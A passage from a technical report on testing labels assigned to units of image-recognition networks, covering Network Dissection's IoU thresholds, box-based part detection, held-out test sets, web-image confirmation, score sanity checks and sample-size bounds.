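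So people can often say where a feature will respond. This result has limited bearing on the dog filter for two reasons. First, the features came from a sparse autoencoder rather than being single convolutional filters. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which only a few are above zero at a time, which is meant to produce units that are easier to understand. Second, the feature had contributed heavily to the network's answer in every new photograph. Participants had to find the feature, not decide whether it was there, so the task doesn't measure false alarms on images without the part.

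In their study, participants' confidence could also be misleading. When they described features in words, they felt surest about those of a network called DINOv2, even though it had the lowest score on the clicking task and its features drew the least consistent descriptions.

Someone who knows what the top images look like may also not know what causes the response. Zimmermann and Borowski (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, asked people which of two patches, when covered up, would change a unit's response more. People were right 68% of the time when they saw synthesised pictures of what excites the unit and 60% of the time with no pictures, so the pictures helped only a little. They did about as well with simple alternatives to the synthesised pictures.

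Some researchers now use a language model to make the predictions. In Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the model receives captions for the patches of five top images, along with the unit's value on each patch, and proposes a concept. It then uses that concept to predict the unit's values on ten other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Five of the ten are also top images and five are random, so the test can reveal false alarms. It mostly doesn't test recall, because five random photographs will rarely contain the part. Chiaburu and colleagues found that this score did not correlate with the standard measures of how interpretable such units are, and that those measures did not correlate with one another.

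The direct remedy is to check the label against the unit's response on every image, including those where the response is weak. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, argue for this and use the correlation between the unit's response and the presence of the concept. The obstacle is cost, which they estimate at about $600 to check one label for one unit with three raters per image.

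Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in their small trial, and this matters most for rare things. If a part appears in one photograph out of 581, like the Monarchs, a 13% error rate would produce about 75 false sightings for every photograph that contains it. Oikarinen and colleagues reduce both problems by mainly showing raters images where the unit is active and a cheap image-and-text model expects the concept, then correcting the statistics for this uneven selection. They also combine the ratings in a way that allows for error. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720. Using a collection where parts such as wheels and legs are already marked avoids this expense, at least for the parts on its list.

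## How closely does the filter match labelled parts?

In some collections of photographs, people have traced the wheels, heads and legs. A program can compare a filter's map with those outlines over thousands of images, including images where the filter responds weakly. Two research groups have done this on a large scale. One compared pixels, gave the filters no help and set a low threshold for a match, while the other compared boxes, gave the filters a good deal of help and set a higher threshold.

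### Network Dissection, step by step

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. It covers 234 kinds of part, with an average of 854 images each, as well as objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They reduced each label to an ordinary English word, so "left front cat leg" became "leg". A filter that responds only to cats' legs therefore gets a lower score because it misses every other labelled leg.

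To score one filter against one part, such as heads:

1. Run the network on every image and record the filter's map.
2. Find the value *T* that only 0.5% of all the numbers in those maps exceed. This is the filter's threshold, and it is the same for every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and keep the region where the map reaches *T*.
4. In each image, measure the area that this region shares with the labelled heads, and the area that the two cover together.
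5. Add up the shared areas over all the images, add up the combined areas, and divide the first total by the second.

If *M* is the filter's region in an image and *L* is the labelled region, the score is

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|.

The filter counts as a head detector if its score for heads is above 0.04. If a filter scores above 0.04 for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the label with the highest score.

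Setting one threshold for the whole collection avoids the problem of the stretched colour scale. The filter imagined earlier, which reached 0.6 on a dog and 14 on a fire hydrant, would probably have no region above the threshold on the dog.

The threshold also makes every filter fire on the same share of positions, 0.5%, however common its part is. AlexNet's fifth-layer maps have 169 numbers each, so this is less than one number per image on average. If a filter fires on a share *q* of the total area and the part covers a share *f*, the IoU can't be higher than the smaller share divided by the larger. With *q* at 0.5%, a part that covers 0.01% of the area can't score above 0.02, even if the filter's highest values all fall on it. An eye filter could therefore fail this test just because eyes are small.

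The method finds few parts. In the scene network described earlier, the units of the last convolutional layer matched 22 kinds of part, and no layer matched more than 25. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also reports how people described the filters of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters confirmed a part description for none of the filters in the first two layers, 13 of 384 in the third, 17 of 384 in the fourth and 16 of 256 in the fifth. In the fifth layer, 114 filters had a confirmed object description. The share of fifth-layer filters with a confirmed part description is about 6%, close to the 7% that Gonzalez-Garcia's annotators found by eye in a different version of AlexNet.

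The raters also judged the labels that Network Dissection had produced. For part filters in the fifth layer, they approved 75% of these labels, compared with 88% of the descriptions that other people had written. They judged from 15 of each filter's strongest image patches, so their approval has the same limits as any judgement based on top images.

A filter can also get a part's name without responding specifically to that part. One fourth-layer filter in the scene network got the label "crosswalk", which Broden lists as a part, although people had described it as "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues treat these as different descriptions of the same visual concept. But a filter for horizontal lines would presumably respond to window blinds and radiators as well as crosswalks.

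### How much overlap is 0.04?

Suppose the filter's region and the labelled heads have the same total area, and a share *x* of each overlaps the other. The IoU is then *x* / (2 − *x*), which reaches 0.04 when *x* is 7.7%. So a filter can pass even when 92% of its region lies outside the heads and it misses 92% of the head area.

The pass mark of 0.04 is still well above chance. If a filter fired at random on 0.5% of the area and heads covered 0.5% of it, the expected IoU would be about 0.0025, one-sixteenth of the pass mark. A score of 0.04 is therefore decent evidence that the filter's activity is related to heads, but it falls far short of showing that the filter is a head detector.

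Published scores are often not much higher. Bau and colleagues list head filters from three networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring grey photographs, with scores between 0.056 and 0.091. If the filter's region and the labelled heads cover equal areas, a score of 0.091 means that only a sixth of the region falls on heads. Filters for whole objects can score higher. The highest score among the examples on their project page is 0.293, for a train filter.

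They defend the pass mark by pointing out that a different one would change the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good defence for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but it doesn't justify calling an individual filter with a score of 0.05 a head detector.

### A filter for outlines

A filter that has nothing to do with heads can pass. For example, an image contains a 40×40-pixel object with a 20×20-pixel head in one corner. The filter responds only to outlines, firing on a border 2 pixels wide just inside the object's edge.

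The border has 40² − 36² = 304 pixels. The head occupies a corner, so two of its sides lie along the border, and the overlap is 2×20 + 2×18 = 76 pixels. Together the border and the head cover 304 + 400 − 76 = 628 pixels. The IoU is 76/628, or 0.12, which is three times the pass mark.

If we add nine headless objects of the same size, the filter fires on their outlines too. The shared area stays at 76, while the combined area grows by 9 × 304 to 3,364. The IoU falls to 76/3,364, or 0.023, and the filter fails.

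If there are *n* headless objects for every object with a head, the score is 76 / (628 + 304*n*), which stays above the 0.04 threshold when *n* is 4 or less. The outline filter therefore passes if at least one object in five has a head. It would probably pass on images of farm animals and fail on images of cars and bottles, even though it outlines objects the same way in both.

Some images in Broden have no part labels, so when Network Dissection scores a filter against a part, it adds up the areas only over images with at least one part label. If the nine headless objects are cars with labelled wheels, their images count and the score is 0.023. The score goes back to 0.12 if they are vases in images without any part labels, because those images are left out.

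Keeping only the best label offers some protection against mistaking an outline filter for a head detector. The outline's IoU is 304/1,600, or 0.19, with the whole object and 0.12 with the head, so Network Dissection would name the filter after the object. This works only if the object has a label, and it doesn't help someone who scores the filter only against heads.

### The PASCAL-Part experiment

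Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether a filter can find parts in the way that an object detector finds objects, by drawing a box around each one. They used PASCAL-Part, one of the collections inside Broden. After they dropped very small and very rare parts, it had 105 parts on 16 kinds of object. The procedure has five steps:

1. Crop the photograph to the labelled object, with a small margin, and stretch the crop to a fixed size.
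2. Take every peak in the filter's map, however low. The peak's value is its score, and its receptive field is its box.
3. Adjust the box with a regressor, which is a formula trained to predict the box around the part.
4. Remove duplicates. Count a box as a hit if its IoU with a labelled instance of the part is at least 0.4, and as a false alarm otherwise.
5. Rank all the boxes by score and compute AP.

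The third step makes a large difference. In AlexNet's fifth layer, the receptive field is a square 163 pixels across. To reach an IoU of 0.4 with a box that size, a part must cover at least 0.4 × 163², or about 10,628 pixels, which is a square about 103 pixels across. Without adjustment, only large parts such as torsos can count as hits, and an ear almost never will.

The regressor has eleven inputs: the peak's horizontal and vertical position, its value, and the eight values around it. It weights and combines these inputs to produce a horizontal and a vertical shift and a new width and height. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained a separate regressor for each pair of filter and part. This is the correction that raised the mean AP of the best single fifth-layer filters from 6.1 to 19.0.

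They argue that a filter deserves credit if it always fires at the same position relative to the part, even if its receptive field doesn't fit the part. That seems right, since a filter that always peaks at the bottom of a wheel carries information about where the wheel is. But a high AP may now be partly due to the regressor.

They also searched for the set of filters whose pooled boxes gave the highest AP, because a single filter may respond to only some of the ways a part can look. They used a genetic algorithm, which started with 200 random sets and recombined and altered the better ones for 100 rounds.

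| Fifth-layer filters used for each part | Mean AP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
| Best single filter | 19.0 |
| Best set found by the search (about 19 filters) | 24.2 |
| The same number of filters, taking the individually best | 18.8 |
| All 256 filters | 9.2 |

The filters that perform best individually often respond to the same appearance of a part, so pooling them mostly adds false detections. The search could find filters that complement each other, and 57% of the filters it chose were not among the best individually.

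With these best sets, as noted earlier, 34 of the 105 parts have an AP above 30 and 71 have recall above 50%. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call the AP threshold of 30 "rather generous" and conclude that the sets are "weak part detectors".

The conditions favoured the filters, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would help parts to show up. The network had trained on these photographs, the search chose its sets using the same photographs that then supplied the scores, and cropping removed most of the background where false alarms might have occurred. Two thirds of the parts still failed, which is good evidence that the layer has no reliable detector for most of them. The results are much weaker evidence that the other 34 have one.

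The conclusion is much the same for other networks. The best sets reached a mean AP of 26.1 in VGG-16, a deeper network, and 18.1 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

### A first-layer filter that finds torsos

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also ran the procedure on earlier layers. A first-layer filter responds to an 11×11 patch, which is enough for an edge or a change of colour but not for a horse's torso. Here are the scores of the best single filter in the first and fifth layers, all with the regressor:

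| Part | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 8.0 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 16.5 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 22.1 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 37.1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 42.9 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| Mean of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 10.0 |

One first-layer filter is enough to pass the 30 AP bar for bottle bodies and for both torsos. Without the regressor, first-layer filters score zero on the torsos. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regressor enlarges the tiny boxes to the right size. The cropping probably explains how the boxes also end up in the right place. Every horse fills the same frame, so its torso tends to be in the same part of the frame. The regressor takes the position of each peak as an input, so it can move peaks inward from either side, and almost any filter with a few peaks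 on the horse might therefore be enough.

Even a fixed box that uses no filter could score well. If the box covers the whole object, its IoU with a part is the share of the object's box that the part's box fills, so it hits any part that fills at least 40%. Bottle bodies, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues describe as "essentially the whole object", should nearly always qualify. Suppose each crop contains one instance of the part and the fixed box hits it in a share *h* of the crops. All the boxes have the same score, so precision is about *h* throughout the ranking and recall ends at *h*, which makes the AP about *h*². A fixed box that hits 55% of torsos would get an AP of 30, and one that hits 85% of bottle bodies would get 72, about the same as the best first-layer filter.

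AP rises with part size (the correlation is 0.7), and they take this to mean that the network learns smaller parts less well. But some of the correlation may reflect that large parts are easier to hit.

The results for bicycle wheels and people's heads are more convincing. Each part fills only about a fifth of the object, and the first-layer filters do badly on both, but the best fifth-layer filters score close to 60. For people's heads, the search found no set of filters that beat the best single one, so that filter is one of the strongest candidates for a part detector in the experiment.

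### Five controls

The first-layer scores are a rough baseline, because they indicate how high a filter can score without recognising the part. A fuller test would run the same procedure on five controls and report their scores beside the filter's:

| Control | How to run it | What it means if the control scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Centre box | Put the same box in the middle of every image, sized like the average part | The part's usual position explains the match |
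| Whole-object mask | Use the labelled object as the filter's region | Any filter for the object would do as well |
| Edge map | Shrink the output of a plain edge detector to the size of the filter's map | Strong edges explain the match |
| Untrained network | Give the same network random weights and take its best filter for the part | The match doesn't depend on training |
| Shuffled labels | Score each map against the part labels of a different image | The filter doesn't follow the part from image to image |

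In the outline example, a region covering the whole object has an IoU of 400/1,600, or 0.25, with the head, which is twice the outline filter's score. A proposed head filter that scored 0.25 on that image would therefore match the head no better than a filter for the whole object.

If shuffling pairs a dog's map with a bottle's labels, nearly any dog filter will score worse than it does with the real labels. Swapping labels only between dogs is a harder test, because a filter that fires wherever dogs' heads usually are will then score about as well as it does with the real ones.

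The controls must also be fitted and scored in the same way as the filter. In the PASCAL-Part procedure, each control should get its own regressor. In Network Dissection, each filter has 234 chances to match a part. If a filter had a 1% chance of passing by luck for each part, and the chances were independent, about 90% of filters would pass for at least one. A shuffled filter must therefore also be scored by its best match among the 234 parts.

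Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet as a control and also followed another AlexNet through training. Object and part detectors began to appear in the second network after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, so the matches come from training and not just from the network's design.

They also replaced the 256 maps of a layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The number of distinct concepts that matched a map fell by 80%, which suggests that individual filters are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures. But Zhou and colleagues show that a mixture can look like a highly consistent head detector in its top images even when its IoU over the whole collection is lower than the best single filter's. These controls concern the number of detectors in a whole layer, so a particular filter that scores 0.05 still needs its own control.

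### The bus units

Gale and colleagues tested some of Network Dissection's successes in a different way. They took 49 units that the method had labelled as bus detectors, from VGG-16 and from GoogLeNet, another image-recognition network. They then ran the networks on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed a school bus, a trolleybus or a minibus, and counted the buses among the 100 photographs that activated each unit most strongly. Some of the results:

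| Network and what it learned to recognise | Unit | IoU with buses | Buses in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 20 | 0.15 | 53 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 191 | 0.15 | 45 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 131 | 0.04 | 8 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 824 | 0.17 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 745 | 0.13 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 494 | 0.11 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 582 | 0.08 | 58 |

Unit 494 had the highest bus score in its network, but none of its top 100 photographs showed a bus. Eight other units also had no buses in their top 100, and only three of the 49 units had a majority. Gale and colleagues conclude that Network Dissection gives misleading estimates of how selective units are.

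The two tests can disagree because IoU measures whether the filter's region covers bus pixels, while the count measures whether the whole photograph belongs to a bus category. ImageNet gives each photograph one category, so a picture of a traffic light with a bus behind it counts as a false alarm even if the filter fires exactly on the bus. The photographs also differ, since Broden includes many street scenes where a bus is one of several objects. A random set of 100 photographs would contain 0.3 bus photographs on average, so 53 in the top 100 is far above chance.

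By contrast, the aeroplane unit described earlier has an IoU with aeroplanes of only 0.09 but a balanced accuracy on photographs of 85.6%, as *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports. A unit with modest overlap can therefore still help show whether a photograph contains the object.

The reply explains some of the gap, but it doesn't justify calling unit 494 a "bus detector", because background buses are unlikely to account for all 100 of its strongest responses. On average the unit responds more to photographs of buses than to others (72.5 against 22.8), but it evidently responds even more strongly to other things.

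The IoU scores are also not strong evidence of selectivity. An IoU of 0.17 could come from a filter that fires only on buses and covers 17% of their area, or from one that covers every bus completely and also fires on almost five times that area elsewhere. Most people would call only the first a bus detector. Reporting pixel-level precision and recall alongside the IoU would distinguish the two cases.

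The two tests agree for the seven VGG-16 units, where those with a higher IoU nearly always have more buses in their top 100. The relation is much weaker in GoogLeNet. A claim about parts needs both kinds of test. Comparing pixels shows whether the filter picks out the wheel or the whole car, and a count over images with and without wheels shows how often it fires for some other reason.

### Parts that nobody labelled

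A filter can't be matched to a part that the dataset doesn't label. PASCAL-Part, for example, has no label for a car's door handle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' annotators named five bicycle parts that it lacks (frame, hub, spokes, tyre and tube) and four bottle parts (base, finish, neck and shoulder).

Suppose a filter detects hubs perfectly, and the labels include wheels but not hubs. If the hub covers 3% of the wheel, the filter's IoU with "wheel" is 0.03, which is too low for Network Dissection to give it a part label. The same filter might score very well in the PASCAL-Part procedure. A hub is always in the middle of its wheel, so the regressor can enlarge the box to fit the wheel, and the filter can be mistaken for a wheel detector.

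Some individual instances of a part are also unlabelled. If a filter covers every head exactly, but people have traced only half of the head area in the images used to calculate the score, its IoU is 0.5, because the unlabelled heads count as false positives.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units* reduces this problem by using a segmentation model, a network that assigns pixels to concepts, to mark 1,825 concepts in the test images, so every image has the same kind of labels. But the IoU then measures agreement between two networks, and a mistake they share can raise it. This happens, for example, if both treat a collar as part of a dog's head.

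Two later datasets, PartImageNet (2022) and PACO (2023), label parts for many more kinds of object than the 16 in the PASCAL-Part experiment. PartImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet, so researchers can use the same images to measure how much a filter overlaps with a part and how it responds to whole categories. No dataset will label every part, though, so a low score can mean either that the filter detects no part or that it detects an unlabelled one.

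## Does the label hold on images that were not used to choose it?

Missing labels can make a good filter score badly. Scores are also often too high, because a method reports the label that scored best out of hundreds, and part of the best score on any limited set of photographs is usually luck.

### Why the winner looks too good

A program might score one filter against 1,000 words that all fit it equally poorly, with a true IoU of 0.20 (counting whole photographs here instead of pixels). It estimates each IoU from 100 photographs in which the filter fires or the named thing appears, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.33 on average. The program reports that word and its score, but the same word will score only about 0.20 on a new set of photographs.

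The problem is somewhat smaller with real lists of words. Many words turn up in the same photographs, so 1,000 words give fewer than 1,000 independent chances, and some words really do fit better than others. But people rarely choose only the word. They may also have used the same photographs to choose the layer, the threshold and one filter out of 256. The genetic search in the PASCAL-Part experiment had the same problem, so its mean AP of 24.2 would probably be lower on new photographs.

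Oikarinen and colleagues state the remedy as a rule: the images that test a label should not overlap with the images that produced it.

### Choosing on one set, testing on another

For the dog filter, the procedure would be:

1. Divide the photographs at random into a choosing set and a test set. Keep near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, on the same side.
2. Make every choice on the choosing set, including the filter, the word and the threshold.
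3. Write the choices down, together with the recall and the false-positive rate that will count as a pass.
4. Run the test set once.

If the label fails and the researcher picks another, the second label needs fresh test images, because the old ones have influenced the choice. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learn their labels on 60% of the images, adjust settings on another 20% and report results on the last 20%.

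A random test set protects against luck, but it may contain very few photographs that can tell a wheel filter from a car filter. Those photographs are near misses. Some show the same object with the part hidden, and others show the same part on a different object. Here is how three possible filters would respond:

| Photograph | Wheel filter | Car filter | Filter for dark round shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
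| Car with its wheels visible | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Car with its wheels hidden | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| Wheelbarrow or pram | Fires | Doesn't fire | Fires |
| Frying pan | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |

The first row can't be used to tell any of the three filters apart, and most photographs returned by a search for "wheel" would fit its description. The second and third rows distinguish the wheel filter from the car filter, but identifying the third filter requires an image of a frying pan.

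Researchers usually have to collect the near misses on purpose. With 100 photographs in a group, a firing rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these filters apart. The wheels should be hidden in several ways, for example by snow, tall grass, a wall or the edge of the picture, since a car in deep snow differs from a car on a road in more than whether its wheels show. Reporting the firing rate for each group is better than pooling the groups into one precision, because the pooled figure depends on how common the researcher made each group.

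### Labels tested on web images

Some researchers use an image search to find their test photographs. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, developed such a procedure for the 64 units of a dense (fully connected) layer. Each unit, like the butterfly unit, gives one number per photograph.

To choose a label for a unit, the researchers collect the photographs that bring the unit to at least 80% of its highest value and those that bring it to 20% or less. Using a list of the objects that people have marked in each photograph, a program then searches about two million classes, taken from Wikipedia, for the one that best separates the two groups. To test the label, the researchers search Google Images for it and run the results through the network. They use 80% of the downloaded images to measure how often the unit fires and hold back the other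 20% for a statistical test. They call the label "confirmed" if the unit fires on at least 80% of the images in the first batch, no matter how often it fires on images for other labels.

One unit got the label "crosswalk". It fired on 165 of the 186 crosswalk images in the first batch (88.7%), and on 28.9% of the images for all the other labels. On the 47 crosswalk images held back, it fired on 43.

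The unit's errors are more informative than these rates. In the examples shown, most of the crosswalks it missed were computer graphics, and one picture was mostly sky, with only a sign to indicate a crossing. The false alarms often showed other road features, and several had bushes in them. The unit fired on 48% of the images from a search for bushes. Dalal and colleagues conjecture that the other road features may have triggered the unit. A few dozen pictures of roads without crosswalks, and of crosswalks seen from unusual angles, would test that directly.

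Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection. They adapted InceptionV3 to recognise ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 collection, then downloaded up to 100 images for each of the 64 labels. They confirmed 32 labels, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. In the earlier study, Dalal and colleagues confirmed labels for 20 of 64 units, and 19 of the 20 passed.

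So half or more of the labels failed on new images, even though each was the best description of its unit on the old ones. Part of the reason may be the "coverage" score used to pick the labels. Coverage is the share of photographs, among those with very high or very low values, that the label puts in the right group. All 32 confirmed labels scored between 0.89 and 0.998, but high coverage didn't mean that a unit was selective. The label "pole, handrail" had a coverage of 0.997, yet its unit fired on 85% of the label's own images and 70% of the others. "Dishwasher" had a lower coverage, 0.945, but its unit was more selective, firing on 96% of the label's own images and 25% of the others.

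On the 20% of images held back, five of the 32 labels that had passed fell below the 80% mark, and three of those five had scored exactly 80% the first time. Selection should produce some drop, because units that barely passed were more likely to have had a lucky first batch than an unlucky one. The average firing rate fell only slightly, from 90.8% in the first batch to 89.4% in the second. The second batch had only 20 images per label, so a unit whose true rate is exactly 80% would miss the mark 37% of the time. The five failures are therefore weak evidence about those particular units.

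### "Cars" and "fence"

Two of the 32 confirmed units show why passing a significance test is different from being selective:

| | "Cars" unit | "Fence" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on images for its own label (first batch) | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Fires on images for other labels (first batch) | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Median value on its own images (held-back batch) | 1.58 | 3.07 |
| Median value on other images (held-back batch) | 1.03 | 1.61 |
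| *p*-value | 0.268 | 0.0006 |
| Result at the 0.05 level | Fails | Passes |

The test is the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the images by the unit's value and checks whether the unit's own images tend to rank higher than the others. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference in ranks at least this large if the label made no difference. The test doesn't use the firing rates or a threshold.

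The test's results imply that a random fence image gets a higher value from the fence unit than a random other image about 72% of the time. For cars the figure is about 57%. A figure of 50% would mean no relation, so the fence unit does carry information about fences. These estimates assume 20 images for the label and about 1,260 others, the count that fits the published percentages.

But judging by their firing rates, both units are poor detectors. If half the images showed a fence, 56% of the fence unit's firings would be correct. The cars unit, which failed the test, would do slightly better, at 57%. If only one image in 20 showed a fence, about 6% of the fence unit's firings would be correct, hardly more than the 5% expected from picking images at random.

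A *p*-value also depends on the number of images. If the cars unit had shown the same small advantage on about 65 car images instead of 20, it would have passed too, without being any more selective.

The fence unit may be more selective than its result suggests, for two reasons. First, the study seems to count any value above zero as firing, because the median for other images is exactly zero for every unit that fires on fewer than half of them. A stricter threshold might separate fence images from the others much better, since the typical fence image has nearly twice the value of the typical other image. Second, the other images may contain fences that nobody searched for. Cars must likewise appear in many of the images for "crosswalk" and "city", but they are unlikely to explain the first "cars" unit's 73%, because a second unit with the same label fired on 90% of its car images and only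 46% of the others.

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) criticises the usual practice of reporting how often the label's images activate the unit (recall) but not how often other images do. It proposes attaching an "error margin" to each label, based on the likelihood that an image that activates the unit fits the label. That likelihood is precision, so it too depends on how common the labelled thing was in the test images.

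### Which scores fall when the label is wrong?

A score is useful for testing labels only if a wrong label lowers it. The pets example in the first section showed that precision can't separate "pet" from "animal" and recall can't separate "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that work for any score.

The missing-labels test starts with a label that fits a unit, erases half of the label's marks at random and computes the score again. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats. The extra-labels test adds marks to random images until the number of marks doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A score passes if it falls noticeably in both tests for more than 90% of the units.

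The arithmetic is easy to follow for an ideal filter. Say that a part appears in 10 of 10,000 images, and the filter fires on exactly those 10:

| Score | Correct label | Half the marks erased | Marks doubled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
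| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

F1 is an average of precision and recall (their harmonic mean), and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Correlation measures how closely the filter's values and the label rise and fall together. Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all of the 10,000 images have neither the part nor a response from the filter, and both wrong labels are still correct for those images.

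The table uses the first section's definitions of precision and recall, which are the reverse of the paper's. The paper's "recall", which fails the extra-labels test, is listed here as precision, and its "precision", which fails the missing-labels test, is listed as recall.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on 18 scores, using simulated units as well as real ones from image and language networks. Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is like correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first, so it is sensitive to a unit's average level. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is closely related to average precision (AP), but they use the label to predict when the filter fires. The AP in this report ranks images by the filter's value, a version they call "inverse AUPRC". Inverse AUPRC narrowly missed passing because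 it failed on concepts that appear in about half the images, and few parts are that common.

Most of the failures happen because the concept is rare. When a concept appeared in more than a tenth of the images, nearly every score distinguished the correct label from one that was too broad. As the concept became rarer, the difference between the two labels in accuracy and several other scores shrank towards zero.

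How the researcher picks the images matters too. Correlation passes the extra-labels test when the images are a random sample, but fails it when half of them are the filter's top images. Such a sample, like the one in the test by Chiaburu and colleagues, contains few images that have the part but don't activate the filter. The 60-image precision measure has the same weakness, but more severely.

The Mann–Whitney test is also affected, because the 72% for fences is the same quantity as a score that Oikarinen and colleagues call "inverse AUC", which fails the missing-labels test. The fence unit's result would therefore look much the same if the unit responded to all kinds of barriers and "fence" were too narrow a description. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that such a score can be the sensible choice when the labels are known to be incomplete, as they are for generated images. The same argument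 applies to web searches, so the Mann–Whitney test is a reasonable choice for the web images, but it is not sufficient on its own.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that a score is good, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, most of them in output layers. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, followed by cosine similarity and AUPRC. Hidden filters may behave differently from output units, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the two tests.

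### How many images are enough?

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. They observe that labelling a filter is roughly the reverse of training a network, because it searches for a label that matches a given filter rather than a network that matches a given label. They can therefore use existing bounds on how much better a network does on its training images than on new ones.

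For a label fixed in advance, the error is, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, no larger than

*r* = √( ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*) ),

where *n* is the number of images that matter for the score:

- For accuracy, *n* is every image.
- For precision, it is the images on which the filter fires.
- For recall, it is the images that contain the part.
- For IoU, it is the images in which the filter fires or the part appears.

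For the last three scores, their table of formulas shows fractions of the collection instead of these numbers. The derivation in their appendix uses counts, and the formula makes sense only with them.

To get the IoU within 0.05 at 95% confidence, set *r* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.69 / 0.005 ≈ 740.

If the program picks the best of 1,000 labels on the same images, the guarantee has to hold for all 1,000 at once, since any of them might win by luck. Yan and colleagues do this by dividing *δ* by the number of labels:

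*n* = ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 10.60 / 0.005 ≈ 2,120.

Each of the 1,000 labels needs about that many relevant images. The winning label's measured score is then within 0.05 of its true score, and its true score is within 0.10 of the best label's true score. The increase in images is modest compared with the thousandfold increase in labels to choose from. Choosing among 256 filters as well gives 256,000 combinations and raises the requirement to about 3,230 images per label.

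If one set of images has already produced the label, a separate test set needs fewer relevant images, about 740, because it has only one label to check.

But relevant images can be scarce. If one photograph in 100 activates the filter or shows the part, finding 740 relevant photographs requires a collection of about 74,000. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of photographs needed.

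The formula gives a wide margin because it has to hold whatever the true score is. For a unit that fires on 64 of 80 images, as several of the "confirmed" ones do, the margin is 15 percentage points either way. A standard interval based on the observed 80% runs from about 70% to 87%, which is still wide for a label whose pass mark is 80%.

Yan and colleagues checked their theory with simulated filters that fire on 5% of images. For a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, estimates of recall were much less accurate than those of precision and IoU, because a collection of 10,000 images has about 10 that contain the concept but 500 on which the filter fires. Estimates of accuracy settled fastest, but that isn't a reason to use accuracy, since it fails both label tests.

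The formula assumes the images are independent draws from the population the claim is about. The pixels of one photograph are not independent, so *n* can't be the number of pixels when IoU is computed pixel by pixel. The formula also doesn't cover a change of population, such as from street scenes to product photographs.

### Would the method choose the same label again?

Yan and colleagues also use bootstrapping to measure how easily a label changes. They draw a new collection of the same size from the original at random, allowing repeats, and run the labelling method on it. After 100 rounds, they count how often the method chose each label for a filter, then add labels to a set, the most frequent first, until the set accounts for at least 95 rounds. This gives each filter a short list of candidate labels instead of one.

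They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which needs no labelled images because it uses a separate image-and-text model to match words to pictures. The table gives averages over units:

| Network | Method | Share of rounds won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.1 |
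| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.6 |

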